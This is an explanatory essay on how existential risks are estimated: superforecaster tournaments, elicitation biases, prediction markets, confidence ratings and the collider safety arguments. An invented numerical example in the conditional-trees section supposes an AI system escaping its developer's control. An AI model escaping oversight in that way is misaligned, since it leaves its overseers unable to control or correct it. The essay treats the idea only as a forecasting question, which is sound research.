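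There are no past existential catastrophes to ask about, so the calibration questions have to cover something else, such as deaths in past epidemics or next year's progress in AI. An expert could do very well on epidemics without knowing whether a society that lost half its people would recover. Yet the scores on these questions determine how much weight each expert gets, which can greatly change the combined estimate. If two experts put an existential risk at 0.01% and 10%, the combined estimate is about 1% when the first gets 90% of the weight and about 9% when the second does.

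Other ways of weighting experts also have problems. Experts can rate one another, but their ratings may mostly measure reputation. Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall tested consistency by asking experts about future sea-level rise twice, two years apart, without letting them look up their first answers. An expert whose answer changed might have been guessing both times or might have read new research in between.

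### Questioning experts who say it cannot happen

An expert's first answer is sometimes hardly an estimate. David Manheim interviewed infectious disease specialists about the possibility of a natural disease killing a billion people. Beard and colleagues, who describe the unpublished study, say the specialists had little training in probability and tended to reject the idea. Many might have written 0% in a survey.

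Manheim pointed out that other natural events can have catastrophic effects and asked for a fundamental reason why a disease could not. He then asked what properties such a disease would need. After this, the specialists gave useful and reasonably similar answers. One still said the event was impossible, but now gave the reason that public health responses would always be good enough to stop it.

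That reason is more useful than the original zero, because somebody can check it against countries with weak health systems. But the interviews do not show whether the new probabilities were more accurate. Manheim challenged people who thought the risk was negligible, so all the pressure was to raise their estimates. A follow-up could ask half the experts to start with reasons the disease might appear, and the other half with reasons it might not. If the two groups then gave very different estimates, the interviewer's questions would be influencing the results.

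The specialists also refused to be quoted because they thought even discussing such extreme events could harm their reputations. If the organiser had published their names with their answers, they would probably have answered differently or not at all.

### Superforecasters and their time limits

The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, found its superforecasters by testing people. It asked more than 2,000 participants for probabilities of world events and gave each forecast a Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The project then gave more weight to the people with the best records. It also improved ordinary forecasters by training them in probability, putting them in teams and tracking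 their results. A single hour of training made a noticeable difference.

Brier scores are almost useless for judging forecasts of very unlikely events. If humanity survives the period, a forecaster who gave extinction a 1% chance scores 0.0001 and one who gave it 6% scores 0.0036. The first forecaster would lose that advantage by giving 94% instead of 100% to one other event that then happened.

The essayist Nassim Taleb and his co-authors criticised the Good Judgment Project as a poor guide to extreme events. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied that it had been designed to help intelligence analysts, which required questions with quick answers. The project aimed to predict events without raising many false alarms, whereas Taleb would accept many to catch a systemic danger. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Tetlock, Ezra Karger and Pavel Atanasov accept that ordinary tournaments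 are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

Longer forecasts may still have some value, even though superforecasters' accuracy drops beyond 12 months. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Predictability tended to decline with time, but not always at the same speed, and specialists did better than generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons. That is some reason to listen to specialists about long periods, at least on subjects with a history, though human extinction has no such history.

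### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit where Tetlock and Karger work, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and climate change. The 172 questions ranged from events that could happen within two years to human extinction by 2100.

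Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and after that in mixed teams. In the fourth and last stage, each mixed team read another team's forecasts and reasoning and could revise its own answers. Participants could win money for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that persuaded others.

Forecasts about 2100 could not be scored in time to reward anyone for accuracy, so the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 5% but thinks the median superforecaster will say 1%. She reports both numbers and earns a bonus if the second is close to the actual median. To do well, she has to understand how the superforecasters reason, but she can do that and still be wrong about extinction.

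The medians for 2100 come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the discussion below it and the institute's later article on AI. The figures for a single hazard come from specialists in that hazard.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster | Expert figure ÷ superforecaster figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
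| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Human extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within a few years. The extinction figures leave out a permanent collapse that leaves survivors, so they should be lower than the same people's estimates of existential risk.

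The groups disagreed about both the chance of a catastrophe and the chance that one would lead to extinction. Dividing the median extinction forecast by the median catastrophe forecast suggests that experts expected about 30% of catastrophes to end in extinction and superforecasters about 11%, though dividing medians is only a rough guide, for the same reason that multiplying them is. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% against 2.13%), but their figures imply that an AI catastrophe, if it happened, would be about ten times as likely to kill everyone.

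The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war in percentage points, but the ratio between their extinction estimates was nearly the same for both hazards. Someone told only that the experts and superforecasters "nearly agreed about nuclear war" may not realise that one group thought extinction from it was seven times as likely as the other did.

The superforecasters put extinction from engineered pathogens at 0.01%, about a seventh of their figure for nuclear war. Ord rated the risk from engineered pandemics 33 times as high as the risk from nuclear war. His figures include unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction, but that is unlikely to explain the reversal. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion* reports that the main tournament did not ask about extinction from pathogens, because its funders worried that the discussion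 could spread dangerous information. The pathogen estimates therefore did not go through the same discussion as the others.

The individual estimates behind the medians also varied widely. Among superforecasters who gave nonzero answers, the highest estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. Many who gave very small numbers probably meant only "almost impossible", since nobody has the evidence to distinguish one in a billion from one in a trillion.

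### Why so few people changed their minds

The organisers hoped that specialists and skilled forecasters would learn from each other. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the two groups should have been able to converge on good predictions but didn't. Few participants changed their forecasts much, even among the most active.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues reported the results in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (*International Journal of Forecasting*, 2025). They find the lack of movement in the forecasts puzzling if participants were Bayesians weighing evidence about a distant future. It is less puzzling if participants looked for support for what they already believed, and did so more freely when no result could embarrass them. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long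 term but not for the short term, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

People can have good reasons to keep their opinions. Two Bayesians who start far apart should stay far apart if neither hears anything new, and many of the participants already knew the main arguments about AI. But this does not explain why people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks, although the evidence for each is different. A belief that affects all three estimates, such as that modern society is fragile, could produce this pattern, and so could a general tendency to expect the worst.

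The format may also have hindered discussion. Participants who replied to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement described slow exchanges in written comments, often with strangers using pseudonyms. One spent about 90 minutes on one early pandemic forecast and recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten most of the details. Another had wanted calls to work through the disagreements. A fifth of the superforecasters and half of the experts dropped out, so the final discussions were left to a smaller, unusually committed group.

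The two groups also differed in their involvement with effective altruism, a movement that gives high priority to existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruist meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The gap between the 6% and 1% estimates could come from expertise, forecasting skill or who agreed to take part. We cannot tell how much each contributed, because the tournament did not recruit experts and superforecasters with similar prior views.

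Forecasters who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates for every risk. This doesn't necessarily favour the lower numbers, because people often assume that others think as they do. If most participants choose low numbers, someone who also chooses a low number will predict them well without knowing anything special about extinction. Some evidence links this skill to short-range accuracy, but nobody has been able to test whether the link holds over a century.

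### Scoring the first answers

By 2025, the outcomes of the first 38 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields. The tournament's best and worst groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. A sample of the educated public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

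Two simple rules, predicting no change and extrapolating the current trend, did better than the typical individual forecaster. Many of the questions suited these rules because they were about slow-moving trends or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual forecaster. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

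The groups' mistakes were different from one subject to another. For AI, the institute compared the probabilities people had given to the results that occurred:

| Test of AI | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
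| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Experts had given each result 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters had. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to one. They were not independent, because a model that improves at reasoning will probably improve on all four tests. If they count as a single piece of evidence, they favour the experts by perhaps three to one.

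Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.6 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts seem to have expected faster technological change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture.

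The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term estimates deserve more trust. It found correlations close to zero between short-term accuracy and people's estimates of the various risks by 2100. With about 170 people, the sampling error in a correlation is usually less than 0.15, so a strong link is unlikely. A weak one remains possible, especially because 38 questions are too few to measure each person's skill precisely.

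Predicting the speed of AI progress correctly also would not settle whether AI could kill everyone. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume human-level or similarly transformative AI by 2070, their median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 rose, in that survey, from 0.225% to 1%. The superforecasters had underestimated AI progress, so they may well need to raise their estimates, but even fully accepting the faster timetable would leave them at a third of the specialists' 3%.

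### Looking for questions that would settle the dispute

Experts and superforecasters disagreed strongly about extinction but agreed on many of the tournament's short-run questions. The answers to those questions could therefore do little to show which group was right about extinction, so the researchers tried to find better questions.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters. Each person drew a simplified Bayesian network of future events and said how the outcome of each event would change their view of the risk from AI. The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions.

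As an example with invented numbers, suppose the question is whether an AI system will escape its developer's control by 2030. A worried expert puts the risk at 10% and the chance of an escape at 20%. She will raise her risk estimate to 30% if a system escapes and lower it to 5% if none does. A sceptic puts the risk at 0.5% and the chance of an escape at 5%. He will raise his risk estimate to 5% if a system escapes and lower it to just under 0.3% if none does.

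If no system escapes, the gap between the expert's and the sceptic's estimates falls from 9.5 percentage points to 4.7. If one does escape, the gap grows to 25 points, although the ratio of the expert's estimate to the sceptic's falls from 20 to six. A question can therefore be useful even when the answer moves people further apart in percentage points, because both have said in advance what they would conclude, which makes it harder for either to explain the result away.

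In 2023 the institute used the same idea in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together on ways to test their views. The study had 22 participants. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Both groups looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

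Neither group moved much towards the other, and participants expected one of the best questions to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. The groups agreed much more about the next thousand years. Over that period, the sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics evidently thought that severe harm was quite likely eventually, but not this century, which the figures of 20% and 0.12% alone don't show.

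### Nuclear war and the expert panel

The institute later studied nuclear risk with the Open Nuclear Network, a non-profit. The study defined a nuclear catastrophe as one that kills more than 10 million people. The median nuclear expert gave a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

These numbers look odd next to the forecasts from the earlier tournament, where a nuclear catastrophe had to kill more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. The superforecasters then gave it a 4% chance by 2100, which is about 0.05% a year. In the later study they gave a 1% chance by 2045, also about 0.05% a year, although the threshold was only 10 million deaths, 80 times lower. The smaller disaster should be more likely, because every war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million.

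The studies used different superforecasters in different years, so the second group may have thought war less likely. Or the forecasters may have shown scope neglect, answering "how likely is a terrible nuclear war?" and paying little attention to the number of deaths. An organiser could test this by asking one group for a probability at each of several death tolls.

The institute's newest project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), is a recurring survey of AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. It matters for existential risk mostly because it collects AI forecasts that researchers can score within a few years. In February 2026 the institute published results from the fifth wave, including superforecasters' views on when AI would match them on a forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*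 complained that the institute's short summary lost the nuance of the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a financial interest in when AI will match them, but its complaint is still a good reason to check a panel's full report before quoting the summary.

### How the answer box changes the answer

The tournament's researchers also asked members of the public to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100, using two versions of the question. People asked for a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others, who saw examples of very unlikely events and were then asked for odds of "one in" some number, gave a median below one in ten million, roughly six orders of magnitude lower.

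The versions differed in both the units and the examples, so nobody can tell which caused most of the change. When asked for a percentage, someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 1% because it is the smallest whole percentage above zero. If she has just read that the lifetime risk of death from lightning is about one in 300,000, she may look for a number in that range instead. Respondents in both groups probably had no definite number in mind before reading the question.

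An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, giving a personal view, thought that tournament participants were less vulnerable to the effect, because the experts already had opinions and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible but untested. A critic in the same discussion pointed out that the effect could be a thousand times weaker among superforecasters and still change their answers by a factor of a thousand. The tournament's participants had also seen a list of seven earlier figures for the risk from AI, four of which were 5%.

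The easiest test would be to ask each expert in both formats, in random order. If an expert writes 2% in one and one in 100,000 in the other, the organiser can show her both answers and ask which she would use to make a decision. Organisers should do the same in surveys of AI researchers, where the well-known medians of 5% and 10% came from questions that asked for percentages.

### Prediction markets

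In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 and trades at 30 cents, the price implies a 30% chance of the event. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% can buy at 30 cents and expect a profit, which pushes the price up. Traders have a reason to look for good information, and thousands can take part. Such markets have done well on some very uncertain questions, including whether physicists at CERN would find the Higgs boson.

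A contract that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct is worthless to its owner either way, because it pays nothing if people survive and she can't collect if everyone is dead. A trader who cared only about money would never buy it, even if she was certain that everyone would die, so its price would stay near zero whatever the risk.

The opposite contract, which pays $1 if humanity survives until 2100, does no better. Suppose a trader is sure that humanity will survive and can earn 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar 75 years from now is worth about five cents to her today, so she won't pay more than that for the contract. A low price would therefore reflect interest rates much more than the risk of extinction. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found that real prediction markets are fairly well calibrated when the outcome is soon, but significantly biased when it is years away.

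A sceptic can get round the payout problem by paying first. Suppose she gives a worried friend $100 now, and he promises to repay $200 in 13 years if the world still exists. An ordinary loan at 5% a year would cost him $189. If he cares only about money, he should accept only if he thinks the chance of extinction by then is above about 6%. But the bet depends on trust, and he might accept just because nobody else will lend to him.

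Beard and colleagues discuss a proposal to trade something that would be useful after a disaster, such as a place in a survival shelter. Its price should rise when people are more worried. However, a shelter is only valuable if somebody survives to use it, so the price would mostly reflect the risk of a survivable catastrophe rather than the risk of extinction.

They also suggest markets on near misses, such as a large asteroid passing closer than the Moon or a terrorist group detonating a nuclear weapon. These markets can pay out normally. Their traders may also tend to accept the existing price because they assume that others know more, but the organiser can at least check the market's record after enough contracts have ended. A philanthropist could make longer contracts worthwhile by protecting traders from inflation and lost interest.

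An analyst still has to convert the market price into an existential risk. If traders give a terrorist nuclear explosion a 2% chance within five years, the analyst then needs the chance that it leads to a large war and the chance that civilisation never recovers from that war. If those are 5% and 1%, the existential risk is one in 100,000, but if they are 20% and 10%, it is 40 times higher. The market can improve only the 2% estimate, which was probably the best known of the three. Near-miss markets also have to avoid paying people who could cause the event, which is a serious problem for a contract on terrorism but not for one on asteroids.

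### Better estimates or better-documented disagreement

Averaging many people's answers clearly helped with the tournament's near-term questions. Structured discussion can't have made the forecasts much more accurate, whichever side was right, because most of them hardly changed during the four stages. The organisers could have got nearly the same median forecasts for extinction from an ordinary survey of the same participants.

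The additional work was still worthwhile because it revealed more than the medians do. The two sides expected many of the same near-term developments but disagreed about whether catastrophes end in extinction, and people's views about one hazard predicted their views about another. Unlike Ord's one in ten for AI, the superforecasters' 0.38% comes with published arguments, so a critic can check whether the superforecasters assumed slower AI progress than has since occurred.

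The choice of panel changed the estimate more than the choice of procedure did. An official would have received an estimate of 6% from the experts alone and 1% from the superforecasters alone. If she trusts both panels equally, she can use the average, 3.5%, but she should also check whether her decision would change anywhere between 1% and 6%. A decision about a cheap safety measure may be the same across that range.

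Organizers of a future tournament could randomly assign people to discuss the questions or work alone, to test whether discussion improves forecasts. It would also help to recruit specialists with no connection to existential risk and to focus on a few central disagreements. Many of the 2022 tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance of that at about 1%, and experts put it at 9%.

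## Reporting an estimate and deciding how much weight it can bear

Once an estimate is public, people tend to repeat the number without its conditions. Ord's one in six made headlines in 2020, and Stern (2023), in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, notes that the Australian politician Andrew Leigh was still citing it three years later. Someone who heard only the number would not know that AI accounted for more than half of the estimated risk, or that Ord meant his figure for each risk as a rough guide.

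### Likelihood and confidence

Climate scientists have a standard way of stating such conditions. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) provides two separate scales. The first, likelihood, expresses the probability of an outcome in words with fixed meanings.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99% to 100% |
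| Very likely | 90% to 100% |
| Likely | 66% to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0% to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0% to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0% to 1% |

The second scale, confidence, measures how far the authors trust the finding. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then use both ratings to choose a confidence level from very low to very high. Confidence is separate from probability, so a gambler can have very high confidence that a fair die has a one in six chance of landing on a six, but very low confidence that humanity has the same chance of catastrophe.

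Giving words like "unlikely" fixed meanings helps because people use them differently. The critic who recalculated Ord's pandemic figure took "unlikely" to mean 10%, but on the IPCC's scale it can mean anything up to 33%. The scale is too coarse at the low end for existential risk, though, because "exceptionally unlikely" covers both one in 200 and one in 200 million. Mastrandrea and colleagues themselves prefer a numerical range when authors know enough to give one.

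Rowe and Beard suggest adding a confidence rating to existential risk estimates. For Ord's total, the evidence is limited, especially on AI and unforeseen threats. Agreement is low, since the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave only a 1% chance of extinction by 2100. Under the IPCC's rules, authors with limited evidence and low agreement report those two ratings and stop there, so a strict IPCC author would leave out the one in six altogether. A version that keeps it as one person's judgement might read:

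> Toby Ord judged in 2020 that humanity had about a 17% chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years, and an 83% chance of avoiding one. If his figures for the separate threats were all three times too high, the chance would be 6%. If they were all three times too low, it would be 47%. More than half of the total comes from unaligned AI. (Limited evidence, low agreement.)

People react more strongly to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest reporting both. The 83% is included for that reason.

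A single rating for the total hides differences between its parts. When one finding depends on another, Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to rate the cause and the effect separately. For an asteroid, that would mean reporting robust evidence and high agreement on how often impacts happen, but limited evidence and low agreement on whether civilisation would recover.

### Wide intervals

Rowe and Beard warn that officials who see a very wide range may wrongly decide that nobody knows enough about the risk to act on it. They also warn that policy makers and journalists often replace a range with a single number, such as its middle or one of its ends.

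Barrett and colleagues gave an interval of 0.001% to 7% for the annual probability of inadvertent nuclear war. Reducing that interval to a single number gives very different results depending on the method. The ordinary midpoint is 3.5%, while the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two endpoints, is 0.08%. If an analyst treats the interval as the full range and assumes a log-uniform distribution, the average is 0.8%.

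Suppose an official compares nuclear war with another hazard that would do the same damage and has a well-established probability of 0.1% a year. If she uses 0.08% for nuclear war, she will rank it slightly lower. But expected losses depend on the average of the analyst's distribution, which is eight times the other hazard's probability. About 86% of that average comes from rates above 1% a year, although the analyst gives only a 22% chance that the rate is that high.

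A wide interval is not evidence of a high risk either, because anyone who knows nothing about a subject can produce a high upper limit. Rowe and Beard's argument is strongest when the upper limit stays high after researchers have tried to lower it. The 37 years without an inadvertent war are a reason to doubt the 7% upper limit. If the analyst cuts it to 3%, the average falls to about 0.4%, still nearly four times the risk from the other hazard.

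An estimator can prevent some of these mistakes by publishing an average along with the range and saying how she calculated it. If she publishes only the range, readers will choose their own middle value.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

An interval may also leave out the possibility that the whole method is wrong. IPCC authors are supposed to state a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high. Yet in 2013 the IPCC reported, with medium confidence, that 1983 to 2012 was "likely" the warmest 30-year period in the Northern Hemisphere for 1,400 years. Readers can't tell whether the authors had already lowered the probability to allow for the doubts behind "medium", or whether they should lower it themselves.

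Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for including such doubts. When scientists calculate the probability of a catastrophe, they assume that their argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability the reader needs is:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The case where the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the reader's estimate. The case where it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the published figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw, so if a refined calculation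 lowered the published figure to one in a trillion, the reader's estimate would hardly change.

One in 1,000 is probably too low an estimate of the chance of a serious flaw in the scientists' work. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many papers with serious errors are never retracted, so the rate of flaws should be higher. Physics may have a lower rate than biomedicine.

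The flaw can be in the theory, the model or the calculation:

- In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody then knew about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat, so the theory he relied on was incomplete.
- In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out reactions involving lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.
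- NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

To find P(A), an analyst can estimate the chance that the theory is adequate, the chance that the model is adequate if the theory is, and the chance that the calculation is correct, then multiply the three.

Model uncertainty is a good reason to distrust a very small risk estimate, but it does not show whether an estimate like 5% is too high or too low. A flawed argument could just as easily have overstated the risk as understated it. Ord and colleagues argue that this hardly matters when the published figure is one in a billion, because almost any other value would be higher. That reasoning does not work for moderate figures. Suppose a reader thinks Carlsmith's 5% for AI has an even chance of resting on a flawed argument. If she would put the risk at 1% without that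 argument, her estimate falls to 3%. If she would put it at 20%, her estimate rises to 12.5%.

Another objection is that the formula could also be wrong, so the doubt never ends. Ord and colleagues accept this but show that it makes less difference than one might expect. Even if there is a 90% chance that readers should take a published estimate of one in a billion at face value, the other 10% raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

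### The particle collider reports

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to two particle accelerators, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven and the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Critics feared that collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a clump of "strange matter" that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

Physicists answered that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe, many at higher energies, and that the Moon and the stars have survived. In an analysis central to the Brookhaven safety report, they worked out what would happen to any strange matter that such collisions made in space. They put the risk of making a dangerous clump at less than two in a billion per year of operation.

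That argument took about 30 steps. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, there is a 0.3% chance of at least one. For the second term of the formula to stay below two in a billion, the chance of disaster if the argument contains a mistake would have to be less than about one in 1.5 million.

The safety argument did have a gap. It ignored the observation selection effect, and the Brookhaven collider had been running for five years by the time Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out. Their own correction, described earlier, was also disputed. The collider may still have been safe, since a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. But careful experts working on a question with enormous stakes had made a mistake that went unnoticed for years.

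In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano made a stronger safety case for the Large Hadron Collider with three arguments in sequence. Several physical theories imply that any black hole would quickly evaporate. If those theories are wrong, a stable black hole would probably keep its electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have made black holes that dense objects could trap. If that is wrong too, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

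If each of the three arguments has a 1% chance of failing and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But the arguments rely on some of the same physics. If there is a one in 1,000 chance of an error that undermines all three, the chance that they all fail is about one in 1,000.

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk and gave no probability, but in a talk in Oxford Mangano gave a figure of less than 10^−40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). That figure may be fair if the physics is right, but it cannot be a reasonable estimate of the overall risk. Even if the chance that the physics is wrong were one in a trillion, and the chance of disaster in that case were also one in a trillion, the risk would be 10^−24, which is 10^16 times higher.

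A reader still has to guess the formula's inputs, so the formula does not supply a better number. Retractions and past mistakes give some idea of P(not A), the chance that the safety argument fails. There are no data for P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if it does fail. One way to estimate this is to ask what probability a person would have given before reading the argument. A physicist who knows of no way for a collider to destroy the planet might say one in a billion. Someone who had taken the critics' worries seriously might say 1%.

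If the safety report has a one in 10,000 chance of containing a flaw, the physicist's overall estimate of the risk is one in ten trillion and the worried reader's is one in a million. With 6.5 billion people alive in 2008, that is 0.00065 expected deaths for the physicist and 6,500 for the worried reader. Ord and colleagues used 1,000 expected deaths as an example of an acceptable limit. Under that limit, the physicist would switch the collider on and the worried reader would not, although both had read the same report and agreed on how likely it was to be flawed.

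The limit of 1,000 is also a guess, and it leaves out the value of future generations. Ord and colleagues therefore thought physicists should not settle the question alone, and called for an interdisciplinary group. The collider has since run without causing a catastrophe, as one would expect whether the risk was one in a million or 10^−40.

### Whether policy should use the numbers

The collider reports at least contained calculations that other physicists could check. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that estimates of extinction from AI have no comparable basis. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a probability can be part of that explanation only if officials can justify it.

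Narayanan and Kapoor consider two ways to justify a risk estimate. Insurers can use past accidents to estimate a driver's risk, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact by combining past impacts with well-tested physics. AI has no similar past events and no theory of that quality, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the published figures as guesses. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal argues that a trend line fitted to deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but would describe current AI rather than the future systems that people worry about.

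Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good forecasting record can show whose guess to trust. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who is identical except that she never goes below 1%. Showing reliably that the first is better would take about a trillion forecasts with the Brier score, or about 100 million with the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record and still give 1% to a one-in-a-million risk.

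They suspect that most of the errors are overestimates, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or forecast it. They acknowledge reasons the estimates could be too low, but set these aside because, in their view, the burden of proof falls on people who want restrictions.

Defenders of the estimates reply that officials cannot avoid judging the risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, where the engineers who warned of danger also had no large statistical trials to rely on. It argues that officials have to work with rough and contested probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options.

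Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, adds in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that critics make forecasts too, because calling a risk "negligible" gives it a probability without stating the number. As evidence that numbers help, she describes the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, when published articles contradicted one another. The Metaculus forecast rose from 34% in mid-December to 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. This is a good example of what forecasting can do over two months, but it is a single case, and people could soon check the answer.

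Hickman also imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million but would raise it to one in 1,000 after a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, which that person considers 1% likely. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one in 1,000 risk already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the starting figure. The mistake shows how easily people can invent probabilities that do not fit together. It also supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the person had said only that she was "not very worried, but would be more worried after an attack".

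Baum, who thinks officials often learn more from an analysis than from its final number, takes a different position from both. According to GCRI's summary of his reply to Beard and colleagues, quantifying a risk is arguably important only when the result would affect a decision. He also warns that quick calculations can have flaws that are easy to overlook, and that careful ones take a lot of work, though decision-makers may never use them.

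### A decision that depends on the figure

Suppose a government could halt the training of the most advanced AI systems for one year, and that this would cost $1 trillion and remove a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI this century. Officials value the loss from extinction at $1,000 trillion, which is $125,000 for each person alive and nothing for future generations. The halt is worth its cost if the risk is above 1%, because a tenth of 1% of $1,000 trillion is $1 trillion.

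In the 2022 tournament, the AI specialists' median of 3% would justify the halt, but the superforecasters' median of 0.38% would not. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the numbers too unreliable for this kind of decision, and the disagreement between the two groups supports their view.

But if the officials reject the halt and accept the other figures, they are acting as if the risk were below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that they are applying a political principle that nobody should impose costs that large without a justification people can check. That position is coherent, although it means accepting whatever the risk turns out to be. However, they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A commenter on their essay asked how they could be confident of that if the evidence is so poor. The objection seems right, because their claim is also a forecast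 about AI and extinction.

Rowe and Beard suggest treating quantified estimates as a general guide to which risks differ by orders of magnitude. Such a guide would be enough if the choice were between a risk of 10%, where the halt is worth $10 trillion, and one in a million, where it is worth $100 million. But the two tournament medians differ by only a factor of eight and fall on either side of the 1% threshold, so a guide this rough does not settle the matter either.

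For Baum, the number matters in this case, so a careful analysis would be worth paying for. It should cover both the size of the risk and the effect of the halt on it. If the halt would remove only a hundredth of the risk, the threshold rises to 10%. If it would increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, no estimate of the risk could justify the halt. Another reader of their essay made the similar point that officials need to know how much a policy would change the risk, which a probability of doom alone does not include.

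### A decision that does not

Now suppose the same government could require AI companies to report serious incidents. The rule would cost $50 million a year and prevent $200 million of ordinary fraud and cyberattacks. It is worth having even if the existential risk is zero, so spending a year estimating that risk would only delay the rule.

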